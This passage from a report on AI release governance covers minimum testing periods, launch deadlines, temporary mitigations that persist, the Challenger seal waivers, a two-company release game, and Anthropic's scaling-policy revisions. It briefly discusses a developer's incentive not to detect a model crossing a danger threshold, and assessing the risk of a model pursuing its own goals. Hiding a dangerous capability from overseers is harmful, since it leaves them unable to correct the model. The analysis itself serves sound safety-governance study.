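The most direct remedy is a rule that guarantees testers a set amount of time with the final model. The six-week schedule from the start of this section shows the effects and limits of such a rule.

| Schedule | Weeks from final model to launch | Tests completed | Latest day to find a fault that engineers can still repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training finishes on time | 6 | All | End of week 2 |
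| Training is three weeks late, launch date unchanged | 3 | Three-quarters | None |
| Training is three weeks late, with a four-week minimum for tests | 4 | All | First day |
| Training is three weeks late, with eight weeks for tests and repairs | 8 | All | End of week 4 |

The four-week minimum guarantees time for the tests but leaves almost none for repairs. Eight weeks would be enough for both, but the developer would waste half of that time whenever the tests found nothing. A better rule is to allow four weeks for the tests and add time only if they find a severe fault, although nobody could then set the launch date until the tests end.

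The rule also has to define the final model. If engineers can keep changing it during the four weeks, testers may spend the whole period on versions that customers never get. But if every small change restarts the four weeks, engineers have a reason to leave minor faults unfixed. A reasonable compromise is to have someone outside the launch team decide which tests a change could affect, and repeat only those.

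Longer tests can carry risks too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems after disclosing breaches of its own. A minimum testing period would be a poor idea for a dangerous model in an environment that can't contain it. In that case, the developer should secure the environment before the period starts.

The drug studies support a minimum review time only indirectly, because they examined maximum review times and none tested a minimum.

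### No launch date until the gate is open

In the earlier break-even example, a delay cost ten times as much in launch week as it had six months before. A company can keep the cost closer to the lower figure if it waits until the model passes its gate before buying advertising or promising a date. A smaller risk is then enough to justify a delay.

Keeping launch dates secret from the public is not enough to prevent deadline pressure. The regulators in the study by Cohen and colleagues rushed before dates that no outsider had imposed, and OpenAI's staff felt pressure before GPT-4o because their own leaders had chosen the date. Developer conferences, the end of a financial quarter and the holidays can become deadlines without an announcement. A company would also need to keep launch dates out of its internal plans, or at least describe them there as the earliest possible dates.

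Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. During such a pause, testers have no launch date to meet. Pressure can return when the company decides whether to resume releases, so it helps to write down beforehand what evidence would be enough to do so.

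Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies for regulators who can't avoid busy dates. One is to cap the number of approvals in a month at twice the average for the previous 11 months. The other is a "holding tank", in which drugs approved just before a holiday would get a final review after it, before going on sale. An AI developer could similarly show a model at its conference but open it to the public only after another review.

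A gradual release also makes any single date less important. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customers approved one at a time (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). When the steps are small, the company loses less by delaying one and learns something from each before taking the next. This doesn't work for downloadable weights, since the first recipient can pass them on to everybody.

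### Someone else to give approval

Separating the approver from the launch team mainly helps when test results are unclear. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has more reason than an independent approver to assume that a worrying test was faulty. The FDA already has this separation, yet its approvals still bunch before deadlines, so independence does not solve the shortage of time.

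The approver needs both independence and the power to extend the schedule. Even if OpenAI's advisory group had been completely independent in May 2024, it would have had little time to study the GPT-4o results. An independent board also cannot stop the release of a model that nobody submits to it, unless a technical control blocks unapproved releases.

### The case for deadlines

Deadlines brought drugs to patients sooner. The average FDA review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If a new drug prevents 600 deaths a year, approving it 14 months earlier prevents 700 deaths. Suppose the hurry also raises the chance of a severe problem by 10 percentage points, roughly the gap in Carpenter's corrected figures. If such a problem would kill 2,000 people, the added risk amounts to 200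 expected deaths, so the faster review is clearly better. If the drug prevents only 60 deaths a year, earlier approval prevents 70 deaths, and the slower review is better.

The FDA's shorter limit for priority drugs follows this reasoning. Cohen and colleagues also accept that if regulators are generally too cautious, a hasty review might leave the public better off, despite more adverse effects. But they note that this would be a reason to relax the standard all year, not only in December.

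There is also evidence that the deadlines did not make drugs less safe on average. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, again including Nardinelli, compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in how often they received boxed warnings. This may be compatible with Carpenter's findings, because the law also introduced fees that paid for more staff. The average review may have improved while those finished just before a deadline got worse. An AI company that shortens its schedule and hires more testers is making a similar change, but the Financial Times' sources said OpenAI had cut both time and resources.

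Delaying a release usually does less harm in AI than in medicine. Most new models replace one that customers already have, so during a delay they go without only the improvement. Delays can also be short. OpenAI launched Astra less than four weeks after announcing that it would delay the model. Delay does more harm when a model can do something valuable that no other can, such as finding flaws in important software before attackers do.

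Deadlines also help testers finish, since they can always think of another experiment and may never report without a date. But the FDA's deadlines are for deciding whether to approve a drug, whereas a developer that sets a launch date before the review is assuming approval. An AI developer could instead set a firm date for the gate meeting and choose the launch date only afterwards. The drug studies suggest that reviewers would still lean towards approval as the meeting approached, so the developer should withhold approval if the evidence is incomplete on the day.

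## Why do temporary mitigations become permanent, and what makes them end?

When a team reaches its deadline before finishing a repair, it often launches with a temporary mitigation that should last only until the repair is ready. Many of these mitigations stay in place for years. Some work well enough, but others leave the organisation with a risk it had agreed to accept only briefly.

Suppose the retailer opens its refund assistant to customers before closing the gap in the records of people who buy without an account. As a stopgap, a staff member reads every reply about such an order before the customer sees it. The permanent fix is a code that the buyer receives by email and must enter. The retailer expects to have it in two weeks.

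### Four reasons a stopgap stays

The stopgap makes the repair less urgent. Before the staff check, every disclosure was an emergency. Once staff catch nearly all of them, engineers have to weigh building the email code against other requests, and whoever builds it may get little thanks. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) drew on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from oil to telecommunications, and concluded that most organisations reward last-minute rescues over the work that prevents a crisis.

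People also treat a period without incidents as proof of safety. Suppose the assistant tries to disclose someone's address once a week, and the staff check misses one attempt in 100. The chance of a full quarter without a disclosure is 88% (0.99¹³), so managers will probably see nothing wrong and may decide they exaggerated the risk. Over five years, the chance of at least one disclosure is 93%.

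Meanwhile, other work comes to depend on the temporary check. The staff who read the replies start correcting mistaken refunds too, and a manager uses their daily count to plan shifts. Removing the check would disrupt both, so the repair is now a larger project than it was in the first two weeks.

Temporary mitigations often become permanent because nobody is responsible for removing them. The launch team has moved on to another product, the support staff carry out the temporary check but cannot write the code to replace it, and the engineers who could write it never agreed to a date. Each group can reasonably believe that the job belongs to someone else.

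### How a backlog outgrows the team

Stopgaps also take time away from the repairs that would replace them. Repenning and Sterman call the general pattern the "capability trap". When managers press for more output, people skip maintenance and improvement, and output rises because equipment and procedures deteriorate slowly. When output later falls, people have even less time for maintenance and skip more of it.

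Managers may misread the early gain. In one of the article's examples, a manager demands six more hours of work a week from each person. Staff make up the time by cutting two hours of breaks and four hours of training and improvement work. The manager sees six extra hours of output, concludes that the staff had been slacking, and presses harder next time.

A small model shows how this could happen with stopgaps. A team has 30 hours a week for upkeep and repair. Each open stopgap takes one hour a week, a lasting repair takes 20 hours, and one new stopgap arrives each week. If *B* stopgaps are open, the team has 30 − *B* hours left for repairs and completes (30 − *B*) / 20 of them. The weekly change in the backlog is therefore

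1 − (30 − *B*) / 20 = (*B* − 10) / 20

With 10 open stopgaps, the team completes one repair a week and the backlog stays level. With 8, it completes 1.1 a week and gradually clears the backlog. With 12, it completes only 0.9 a week, and the backlog grows faster and faster as upkeep takes more of the team's time.

| Week | Open stopgaps, starting from 8 | Starting from 10 | Starting from 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
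| 0 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 13 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 26 | 3 | 10 | 17 |
| 39 | 0 | 10 | 23 |
| 52 | 0 | 10 | 35 |

In the right-hand column, the backlog passes 30 after about 48 weeks. Upkeep then takes every available hour, so the team makes no repairs. The two teams began only four stopgaps apart and may have worked equally hard.

A launch can push a healthy team over the limit. If the team with eight stopgaps suspends repairs for three weeks to help with a release, it returns to a backlog of 11. The backlog then keeps growing, and after more than a year all repairs stop.

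Reducing a backlog of stopgaps takes far fewer extra hours if the team acts early. The backlog stays the same size when the number of open stopgaps equals the team's weekly hours minus 20. To start reducing it, the team needs just over two extra hours a week with 12 open stopgaps, but more than 20 with 30 open.

Real stopgaps differ in size, and a sensible manager would probably send help before repairs stopped. The model also leaves out the harm that a stopgap may fail to prevent. But it explains how a team can agree that every stopgap should be removed and still remove none.

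Repenning and Sterman describe two companies that escaped a similar trap in maintaining industrial equipment. At one of them, the chemical company Du Pont, staff learned through a simulation game that more planned maintenance would make results worse before it made them better. Plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993 cut direct maintenance costs by 20% on average, while costs at 23 comparable plants rose by 7%. Plants were not assigned at random, so those that joined may have had better managers to begin with.

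The other company was BP. Maintenance costs at its oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, rose by 30% in the first six months of the programme. Managers who had played the game expected this and continued. One team then stopped the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. The work took two weeks and cost $5,000, and team members had known how to do it for eight years.

### Stopgaps in software

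Programmers often mark a stopgap with a code comment such as "TODO: fix this properly". Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt and can search a project's history to see when each comment appeared and disappeared. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) examines these histories for 477 open-source projects, 159 in each of three groups.

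| | Language-model projects | Other machine-learning projects | Other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median survival of a stopgap | 553 days | 401 days | 776 days |
| Share of all stopgaps removed | 49% | 54% | 56% |
| Share of files whose first stopgap was removed | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

Stopgaps in AI code disappear sooner than those in other software, though half of those in language-model projects still last more than a year and a half. The first stopgap in a file almost never disappears. Selvanayagam and colleagues believe that programmers clean up recent, local shortcuts but build later code around the early ones, until changing them takes too much work.

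These figures are approximate because a program identified the comments. When the researchers checked 377 of the comments it found in language-model projects by hand, 44% did not describe stopgaps. A programmer can also delete a comment without repairing the code, or repair the code and forget to delete the comment. The gap between 49% and 4.2% is so wide that the counting method may account for part of it.

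*An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021), an earlier study, found a more hopeful result for some structural shortcuts. In seven deep-learning frameworks, the shared tools programmers use to build AI models, developers removed "design debt", which concerns how the code is organised, faster than any other type of debt. Many other projects rely on these frameworks, so their developers may have more reason to tidy them than the developers of a typical project.

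*A First Look at the Lifecycle of DL-Specific Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Recupito, De Martino and colleagues, 2025) traced 185 stopgaps in 40 deep-learning projects. The oldest were in code for training models and managing hardware. However, every stopgap in the sample was still in the code when the study began, so the results cannot show how soon programmers usually fix them.

One of their examples shows how other work comes to depend on a stopgap. A test used an outdated image format, and the programmer explained in a comment that this was only to avoid changing the old expected results. Replacing the format was a small repair, but anyone who did it would also have to work out new expected results.

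Ownership is a particular problem when a repair depends on outsiders. About 11% of the stopgaps that Selvanayagam and colleagues could classify were waiting for a change in someone else's software. One was marked "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated", referring to a library for running AI models on different hardware. The library's developers do not know about the comment, and the programmer who wrote it may have left by the time the update arrives.

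The location of these stopgaps matters for releases because one in deployment code can affect users immediately. Of those the researchers linked to a stage of development, 30% were in the code for deploying and monitoring models, compared with 8% in the code for evaluating them.

### Google's blocked label and its paused feature

Google has used one stopgap that lasted for years and another that ended within months. In 2015, shortly after Google Photos launched, a Black software engineer, Jacky Alciné, found that the app labelled pictures of him and a friend as "gorillas". Google apologised and blocked the label. According to Museum of Failure's *Google Photos*, Google also blocked "chimpanzee" and "monkey", so the app could not find pictures of those animals either.

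PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reported that the block was still in place in May 2023, eight years later. A Google spokesman told The New York Times that year that the benefit of such labels did not outweigh the risk of harm. The most recent account, an undated Museum of Failure page, describes the block as still in place nearly a decade after the incident.

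Google still blocks some search terms in Google Photos for other reasons. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) found in August that users could not search their own photos for "cannabis" or "marijuana", even where the drug is legal.

In February 2024, users found that Gemini, Google's AI assistant, drew historically inaccurate pictures, including Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Second World War. Google temporarily stopped Gemini from generating any images of people and promised extensive testing before it restored the feature. An executive hoped this would take a couple of weeks, but it took six months. In late August, Google announced a new image model that could draw people, at first only for paying subscribers using English.

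The difference probably comes from how much each restriction hurt Google. Few people search their photos for gorillas, so Google lost little by keeping that search blocked. Many people wanted Gemini to make pictures of people, rival products could do it, and every refusal reminded users of the embarrassment. Google therefore had a strong commercial reason to finish the repair. Even so, it kept part of the restriction, and the new model would not make photorealistic images of identifiable people or depict children.

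Google's pause in the rollout of Ask Photos, a Gemini-powered search feature, was shorter still. PhoneArena's *Gemini broke Google Photos search, and users aren't happy* quotes a project manager who announced in June 2025 that Google had paused the rollout and would ship an improved version in about two weeks. The problem was slow and poor results, not safety, so Google could more easily judge when it was fixed.

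AI developers' pauses in training fit this pattern. OpenAI's second pause of 2026 held up the company's most valuable work for 11 days, then ended. A filter that inconveniences a few customers could remain for years under the same managers. But the delay that makes a company end a pause can also make it resume before the repair is good enough, so ending a pause early is not in itself a success.

### The space shuttle's launch constraint

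NASA's handling of its booster seals shows how a temporary exception can become routine through repetition. Each space shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, built in segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints to keep burning gas from escaping. In January 1986, a joint on Challenger's right booster failed, and all seven people on board died.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to a 1977 test in which the joint opened under pressure, although its designers had expected it to close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called the design unacceptable. Gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in 1981. As more flights returned with damage, NASA and the booster manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

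On a flight in April 1985, the first O-ring in the joint between a booster and its nozzle never sealed. It lost 0.171 inches of material, nearly twice the 0.090 inches that engineers had calculated as the maximum. The second ring held, but gas had started to erode it too.

After inspectors found this damage, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint in July. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint applied until engineers had resolved the problem or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy could also waive the constraint, and he did so for six flights in a row.

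Mulloy testified that the constraint required his team to "address" the problem before each flight by checking whether the latest damage was within past experience. Each damaged ring that held widened the range of damage that would pass the next check. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this to Russian roulette. With a one-in-six chance of disaster per flight, six flights would all return safely about a third of the time ((5/6)⁶ ≈ 33%). By the 3 / *n* rule used earlier for the refund assistant, the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last were enough to rule out only a risk above about 12% per flight.

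NASA also relied on a stopgap that made the damage more frequent. Technicians tested the seals before flight by forcing air between the two rings. They raised the pressure because putty in the joint could hide a faulty ring at lower pressures. But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty that could let hot gas reach the rings. The share of flights with damage at the nozzle joint rose from 12% to 56% after the first pressure increase, and to 88% after the second. Mulloy and Thiokol's engineers knew the test could cause these holes.

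Too few people worked on the permanent fix. Thiokol set up a task force in August 1985, but by October one of its managers reported that only eight to ten engineers were fully committed to it and began a memo with the word "HELP!" In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in the tracking system, although nobody had solved it. The engineer Brian Russell, when asked why, said, "Because I was asked to do it." He understood that a director at Marshall wanted long-open problems off the list.

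Marshall's staff recorded the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy testified that the closure was a mistake and that he had waived the constraint for Challenger as well, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no record of a waiver for that flight. The commission also found that the senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the constraint or the six earlier waivers.

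The constraint applied to the nozzle joint, but the joint that failed on Challenger was between two segments, where NASA had set no constraint. If Mulloy had enforced the constraint, Challenger would still have stayed on the ground until engineers had dealt with the nozzle joint, because a constraint on either joint stopped the whole shuttle. Nobody can know whether they would have repaired the other joint at the same time, though Thiokol's task force was working on both.

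### When is a lasting stopgap good enough?

Keeping a stopgap can be reasonable. Suppose the retailer's staff check costs £100 a week, the permanent repair, an email code, would cost £3,000, and the retailer plans to replace the whole assistant in 26 weeks. Keeping the check until then would cost £2,600, which looks £400 cheaper than the repair.

The comparison changes when the retailer counts the disclosures that staff miss. At one attempt a week and a 1% miss rate, it should expect 0.26 disclosures over the 26 weeks. If each does £5,000 of harm, mostly to the customer, the expected harm is £1,300. That brings the total cost of keeping the check to £3,900, so the repair is worth making. If the retailer planned to replace the assistant in ten weeks, the total would be £1,500, and keeping the check would be the better choice.

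Google's block on the label is easier to justify than its age suggests. Suppose the app examines a billion photos of people a day and mistakes a person for an ape once in ten million. Even that excellent error rate would produce 100 insulting labels a day. The downside of the block is that some users can't find their zoo pictures. A careful company could decide to keep the block permanently, and the spokesman's 2023 statement suggests that Google did.

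However, the block does not fix the underlying fault. If the software recognised dark-skinned faces less reliably in 2015, it might have made other mistakes about the same people, which blocking words would not prevent. Removing the most offensive label also removed the clearest sign that something was wrong, so Google would have needed separate tests to find out whether later versions had improved.

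Some stopgaps also become less effective over time. Blocking a word doesn't, but the retailer's staff check is likely to get worse, because a person who has read 5,000 harmless replies will probably read the next one less carefully. The retailer should therefore measure the miss rate regularly, for example by adding a few test disclosures to the replies that staff read.

If an organisation decides to keep a stopgap, it should record it in the risk register as a lasting measure rather than a temporary one, set a review date, and formally accept the remaining risk. Keeping a stopgap can be the right decision, but a register entry that still lists a repair nobody intends to make will mislead later readers.

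### A waiver with an end date

Under the gate record for the refund assistant, the chief executive could allow a trial with at most 200 customers for 14 days. If she had done so instead of leaving the gate closed, the waiver might have read as follows.

| Part of the waiver | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unmet condition | An order number alone opens the record of a buyer without an account |
| Scope | Version 1.8, for 200 named customers |
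| Temporary mitigation | Staff read every reply about an order without an account before the customer sees it |
| Lasting repair | A code sent to the buyer's email address |
| Owner of the repair | The head of the checkout team, with two engineers free of other work until 24 March |
| Granted | 10 March, by the chief executive, with a copy to the audit committee |
| Progress check | 17 March: the code works in a test system, or the owner reports to the chief executive |
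| Expires | 24 March at 10:00 |
| On expiry | The assistant loses access to the order database, and staff handle all refunds |
| Early end | Immediately, if any customer sees another person's record |
| Renewal | Once, for at most seven days, by the audit committee, with new evidence |
| Closure | Testers repeat all 3,000 attempts without a disclosure, and the support manager then ends the staff check |

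The entries address the four causes. The small trial keeps the repair urgent, because the retailer cannot open the assistant to everyone without it. Renewal requires new evidence, so two weeks without an incident are not enough. The short term leaves little time for other work to come to depend on the staff check. The repair also has an owner with two engineers and time to do the work. These resources matter as much as the deadline, because without them the owner would have to request a renewal.

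### Do expiry dates work?

An expiry date has little effect if nothing changes when it passes. US government departments normally authorise a computer system before they use it, which includes formally accepting its security risks. In 2018, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the department was running 64 systems without a valid authorisation.

Under a default of shutdown, the system stops on the expiry date unless someone decides to continue it, whereas an ordinary expiry date requires someone to decide to stop it. US federal agencies already work under this default when they use high-impact AI. The default is most reliable when software enforces it, for example by making the assistant's database password expire at 10:00 on 24 March.

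The default must be for the permission to expire and the protection to stay in place. If Google had set its block on the label to expire automatically in 2016, the app might have started applying that insulting label to people again. For the retailer, the assistant's access should end on 24 March, but the staff check should continue for as long as the assistant can send replies.

Shutdown can also do harm, as in the earlier example of a hospital's sepsis warning system. Managers who expect such harm will renew the mitigation regardless of the evidence, so the organisation needs a tested way to work without the system before it sets the expiry date. The retailer has one because its staff can handle refunds themselves. The date should also avoid the end of a month and the days before a holiday, because drug regulators rushed their approvals at those times.

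Lawmakers have used similar rules, called sunset clauses, for decades, with mixed results. A sunset clause ends a law or an agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It renewed the other two repeatedly until March 2020, when lawmakers could not agree on new terms and the provisions lapsed, more than 14 years after their original expiry date.

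American states applied the idea to their own agencies through sunset laws. Colorado passed the first in 1976, and 36 states had one by the early 1980s. Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted these laws, reported in 1982 that states had ended about one in five of the agencies they reviewed. About a dozen states later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took so much time. The agencies were not chosen for review because they were temporary, so a good rule for stopgaps might end a larger share. But the states' experience suggests that most reviews end in renewal and that frequent reviews wear out the reviewers.

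The effect of an expiry date depends on how often someone refuses to renew. If a waiver comes up for renewal every month and the approver agrees 90% of the time, it has a 28% chance of surviving 12 renewals (0.9¹²). If the approver agrees 99% of the time, the chance is 89%. Although Mulloy's constraint came up for review before every flight, he waived it every time.

### Senior approvers and caps on open waivers

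If each renewal had required a more senior person's signature, NASA's leaders would have learned about the seals. This requirement also makes asking for a renewal more awkward, which gives a team another reason to finish the repair. But a senior person may care even more about the schedule than the manager who signed first, and will usually know less about the fault.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that, over 22 years, managers had come to treat insulating foam hitting the shuttle during launch as a maintenance issue, until one strike fatally damaged Columbia, which broke up in 2003. The board therefore put more weight on the independence of whoever decides on waivers than on their rank. It wanted a technical authority outside the shuttle programme to own the safety requirements and decide on all waivers, so that the people responsible for cost and schedule could not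 grant their own waivers.

The board's model was SUBSAFE, the programme the US Navy created after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. SUBSAFE grants few waivers, and a submarine's programme managers cannot change a requirement without approval from two other organisations, one that owns the requirements and one that checks compliance. The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. The launches it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The rockets and their missions also differed, so independent checking may explain only part of the gap.

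Even independent approvers can't review waivers properly if there are too many to read. The space shuttle's list of critical items tracked 5,396 hazards, of which 4,222 were in the most serious categories. NASA had waived its requirements for 3,233 of these, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. No manager could have had a clear picture of the combined risk.

NASA then audited its waivers of every kind. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, a 2005 newspaper report, describes a two-year review that reduced them from nearly 6,000 to about 500. At ten minutes per waiver, a manager would need about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, to read the old list and about two weeks to read the new one.

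Most of this 90% reduction came from removing waivers for parts that no longer flew, waivers for systems that engineers had since redesigned, and duplicate waivers for the same problem, rather than from repairs. Managers could then see which waivers described a current danger. A single clean-up evidently does not last, since NASA had carried out a similar purge after Challenger and most of the waivers in force in 2003 dated from that time.

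A cap on open stopgaps would make the clean-up continuous. In the backlog model, a team limited to eight open stopgaps always has 22 hours a week for repairs, enough to complete 1.1 repairs a week while one new stopgap arrives. Its backlog can never grow past ten. If new stopgaps arrive faster than the team can repair them, it has to postpone a release until it has closed an old stopgap, so the people who plan launches can see that the backlog is delaying them.

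A cap also gives people a reason to cheat. A team at its limit can combine two stopgaps in one entry, mark an unsolved problem as closed, as Thiokol proposed, or leave a new stopgap out of the register. It may also close the trivial items and leave the dangerous one open. To discourage this, an organisation could have outsiders check a sample of closed entries and set a separate, lower cap for severe risks. None of the cases here tests a cap directly, so the argument for one rests mainly on the model and on what happened to NASA without one.

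The Navy's approach to submarines not yet recertified under SUBSAFE may be the most useful to copy. It let them sail but restricted their depth and manoeuvres until they passed, so a captain who wanted full use of a submarine had a reason to want the repair. This did not guarantee safety or quick repairs, since the Navy lost a second submarine, the Scorpion, in 1968 before it had finished that work. The retailer's limit of 200 customers has the same purpose, which it would stop serving if the company raised the limit to 2,000 before finishing the email code.

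## Do decisions made in advance survive competition?

The retailer can keep its refund assistant in a small trial without losing many shoppers to other retailers. But an AI developer that holds back a model may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that releases its own. The developer then has a reason to drop a rule it wrote when the danger was still distant, even if its managers believe in the rule.

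### A game between two companies

Suppose two developers each have a new model with a safety fault that would take three months to repair. Each can wait for the repair or release the model now. If both wait, each earns $1 billion. If only one releases now, it gains an extra $200 million from customers who switch to it, and the other loses $400 million because some of its staff and investors leave too. Each faulty release also costs each company $300 million in expected damage, since an accident with one company's model would turn the public against the other's.

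| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 3, B earns 9 |
| **A releases** | A earns 9, B earns 3 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

Both companies do best if both wait. But if B is going to release anyway, A earns 4 by releasing and only 3 by waiting. A's choice therefore depends on *q*, the probability it gives to B's waiting. Waiting is better for A when

10*q* + 3(1 − *q*) > 9*q* + 4(1 − *q*), which gives *q* > 1/2

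Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. A believable promise helps here because it raises the rival's estimate of *q*. A company that expects its rival to wait has no reason to break its own promise.

If a lone release gained 4 instead of 2, the company that released alone would earn 11, and each company would do better by releasing, whatever its rival did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which promises fail because each side gains by breaking them. Making waiting the better choice would require a penalty of more than 1 ($100 million) on a company that releases.

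Which game AI developers are playing depends on how much they gain by moving first. A few weeks' lead with a chatbot may be worth little, but a lead in using AI to speed up AI research could be worth far more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus Anthropic filed to go public as a plan to gain the second kind of lead. By his account, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to gain that lead, and that it won't slow frontier AI development on its own. Prospectuses tend to stress dangers to the business, so these statements may overstate how little choice the company thinks it has.

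### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI in which Williams and Freund give their own views. Anthropic's framework defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. The company presented it as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models until safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause whenever the safeguards weren't ready.

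By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a hard gate. Either a model had to be far enough below the thresholds, or Anthropic had to put the stricter safeguards in place and confirm that the model needed nothing beyond them.

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. The second version, published in October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act. Having a rival close behind is normal in a competitive industry, so Anthropic might well expect to use the revised exception, which was no longer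 limited to emergencies.

Other revisions replaced fixed conditions with judgement. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring an overall argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before it had models at the current one. Each change had a sensible reason, such as tests going out of date, but together they left outsiders with fewer conditions to check.

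### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, rewrote the policy. It separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | An implied promise to pause | No general promise, though Anthropic may still pause |
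| If rivals are less careful | Strict safeguards by default, which Anthropic may lower | Existing safeguards by default, which Anthropic raises in certain cases |
| Protection of model weights from state-backed thieves | A future requirement | A recommendation for the industry |
| Safety goals | Broad standards for future levels | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap with target dates, which is not binding |
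| Account of overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but the change in default still matters. Under the old policy, someone at Anthropic had to justify lowering a safeguard, while under the new one, someone has to show that the conditions for raising it are met.

In the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, the promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which are models that cross a threshold for automating AI research. The promise to match a competitor's better safeguard is not limited to those models.

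| What Anthropic would have to know | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
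| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first two rows cover a company with no close rival and a company whose rivals are all careful. Neither covers the case in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or hard to observe. This is when *q* is low or unknown in the game above, and when a company most needs a rule if it is to wait. Anthropic stated in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but rivals can't tell from that what it will do.

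### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is that total risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of development, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

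Whether this justifies staying in the race depends on numbers nobody has. Suppose a careful company's models add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and its rivals' models would add 10 if the company didn't exist. If the company's research and example reduce the rivals' 10 points to 9, its presence raises the total from 10 to 11, but if they reduce them to 7, the total falls to 9. The argument works only if the company removes more risk from its rivals' models than it adds through its own, and the company has a strong interest in believing that it does.

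Some requirements may also have been impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which described the highest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its future levels loosely enough to pass them, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

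The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to notice that a model had crossed a threshold, because declaring the crossing would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The break-even rule shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose that failing to recognise a dangerous model would cost $10 billion. If declaring the crossing triggers safeguards that cost $100 million, the company should declare it once the probability that the model is dangerous reaches 1%. If it triggers a pause that costs $5 billion, the break-even probability rises to 50%. People interpreting an unclear test would know which reading would be more expensive for their employer.

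On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold at which a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The company published a report on that risk anyway. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold. Outsiders had to trust a close judgement by a company with a stake in the result, though nothing shows that the judgement was wrong.

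### The critics' case

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. Their main worry was that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have embarrassed the company and perhaps brought in regulators, while a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Publishing a report that acknowledges high risk but justifies the release is unlikely to have the same effect.

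They raised several other objections:

- Anthropic had let people believe that the old promise was binding despite the escape clause, so some now trust its other promises less.
- Companies that had copied Anthropic's policy might weaken their own promises without adopting its new reports.
- If competition is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier promoted if-then commitments and led the rewrite, considered sufficient regulation unlikely.
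- Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releases above a certain capability.

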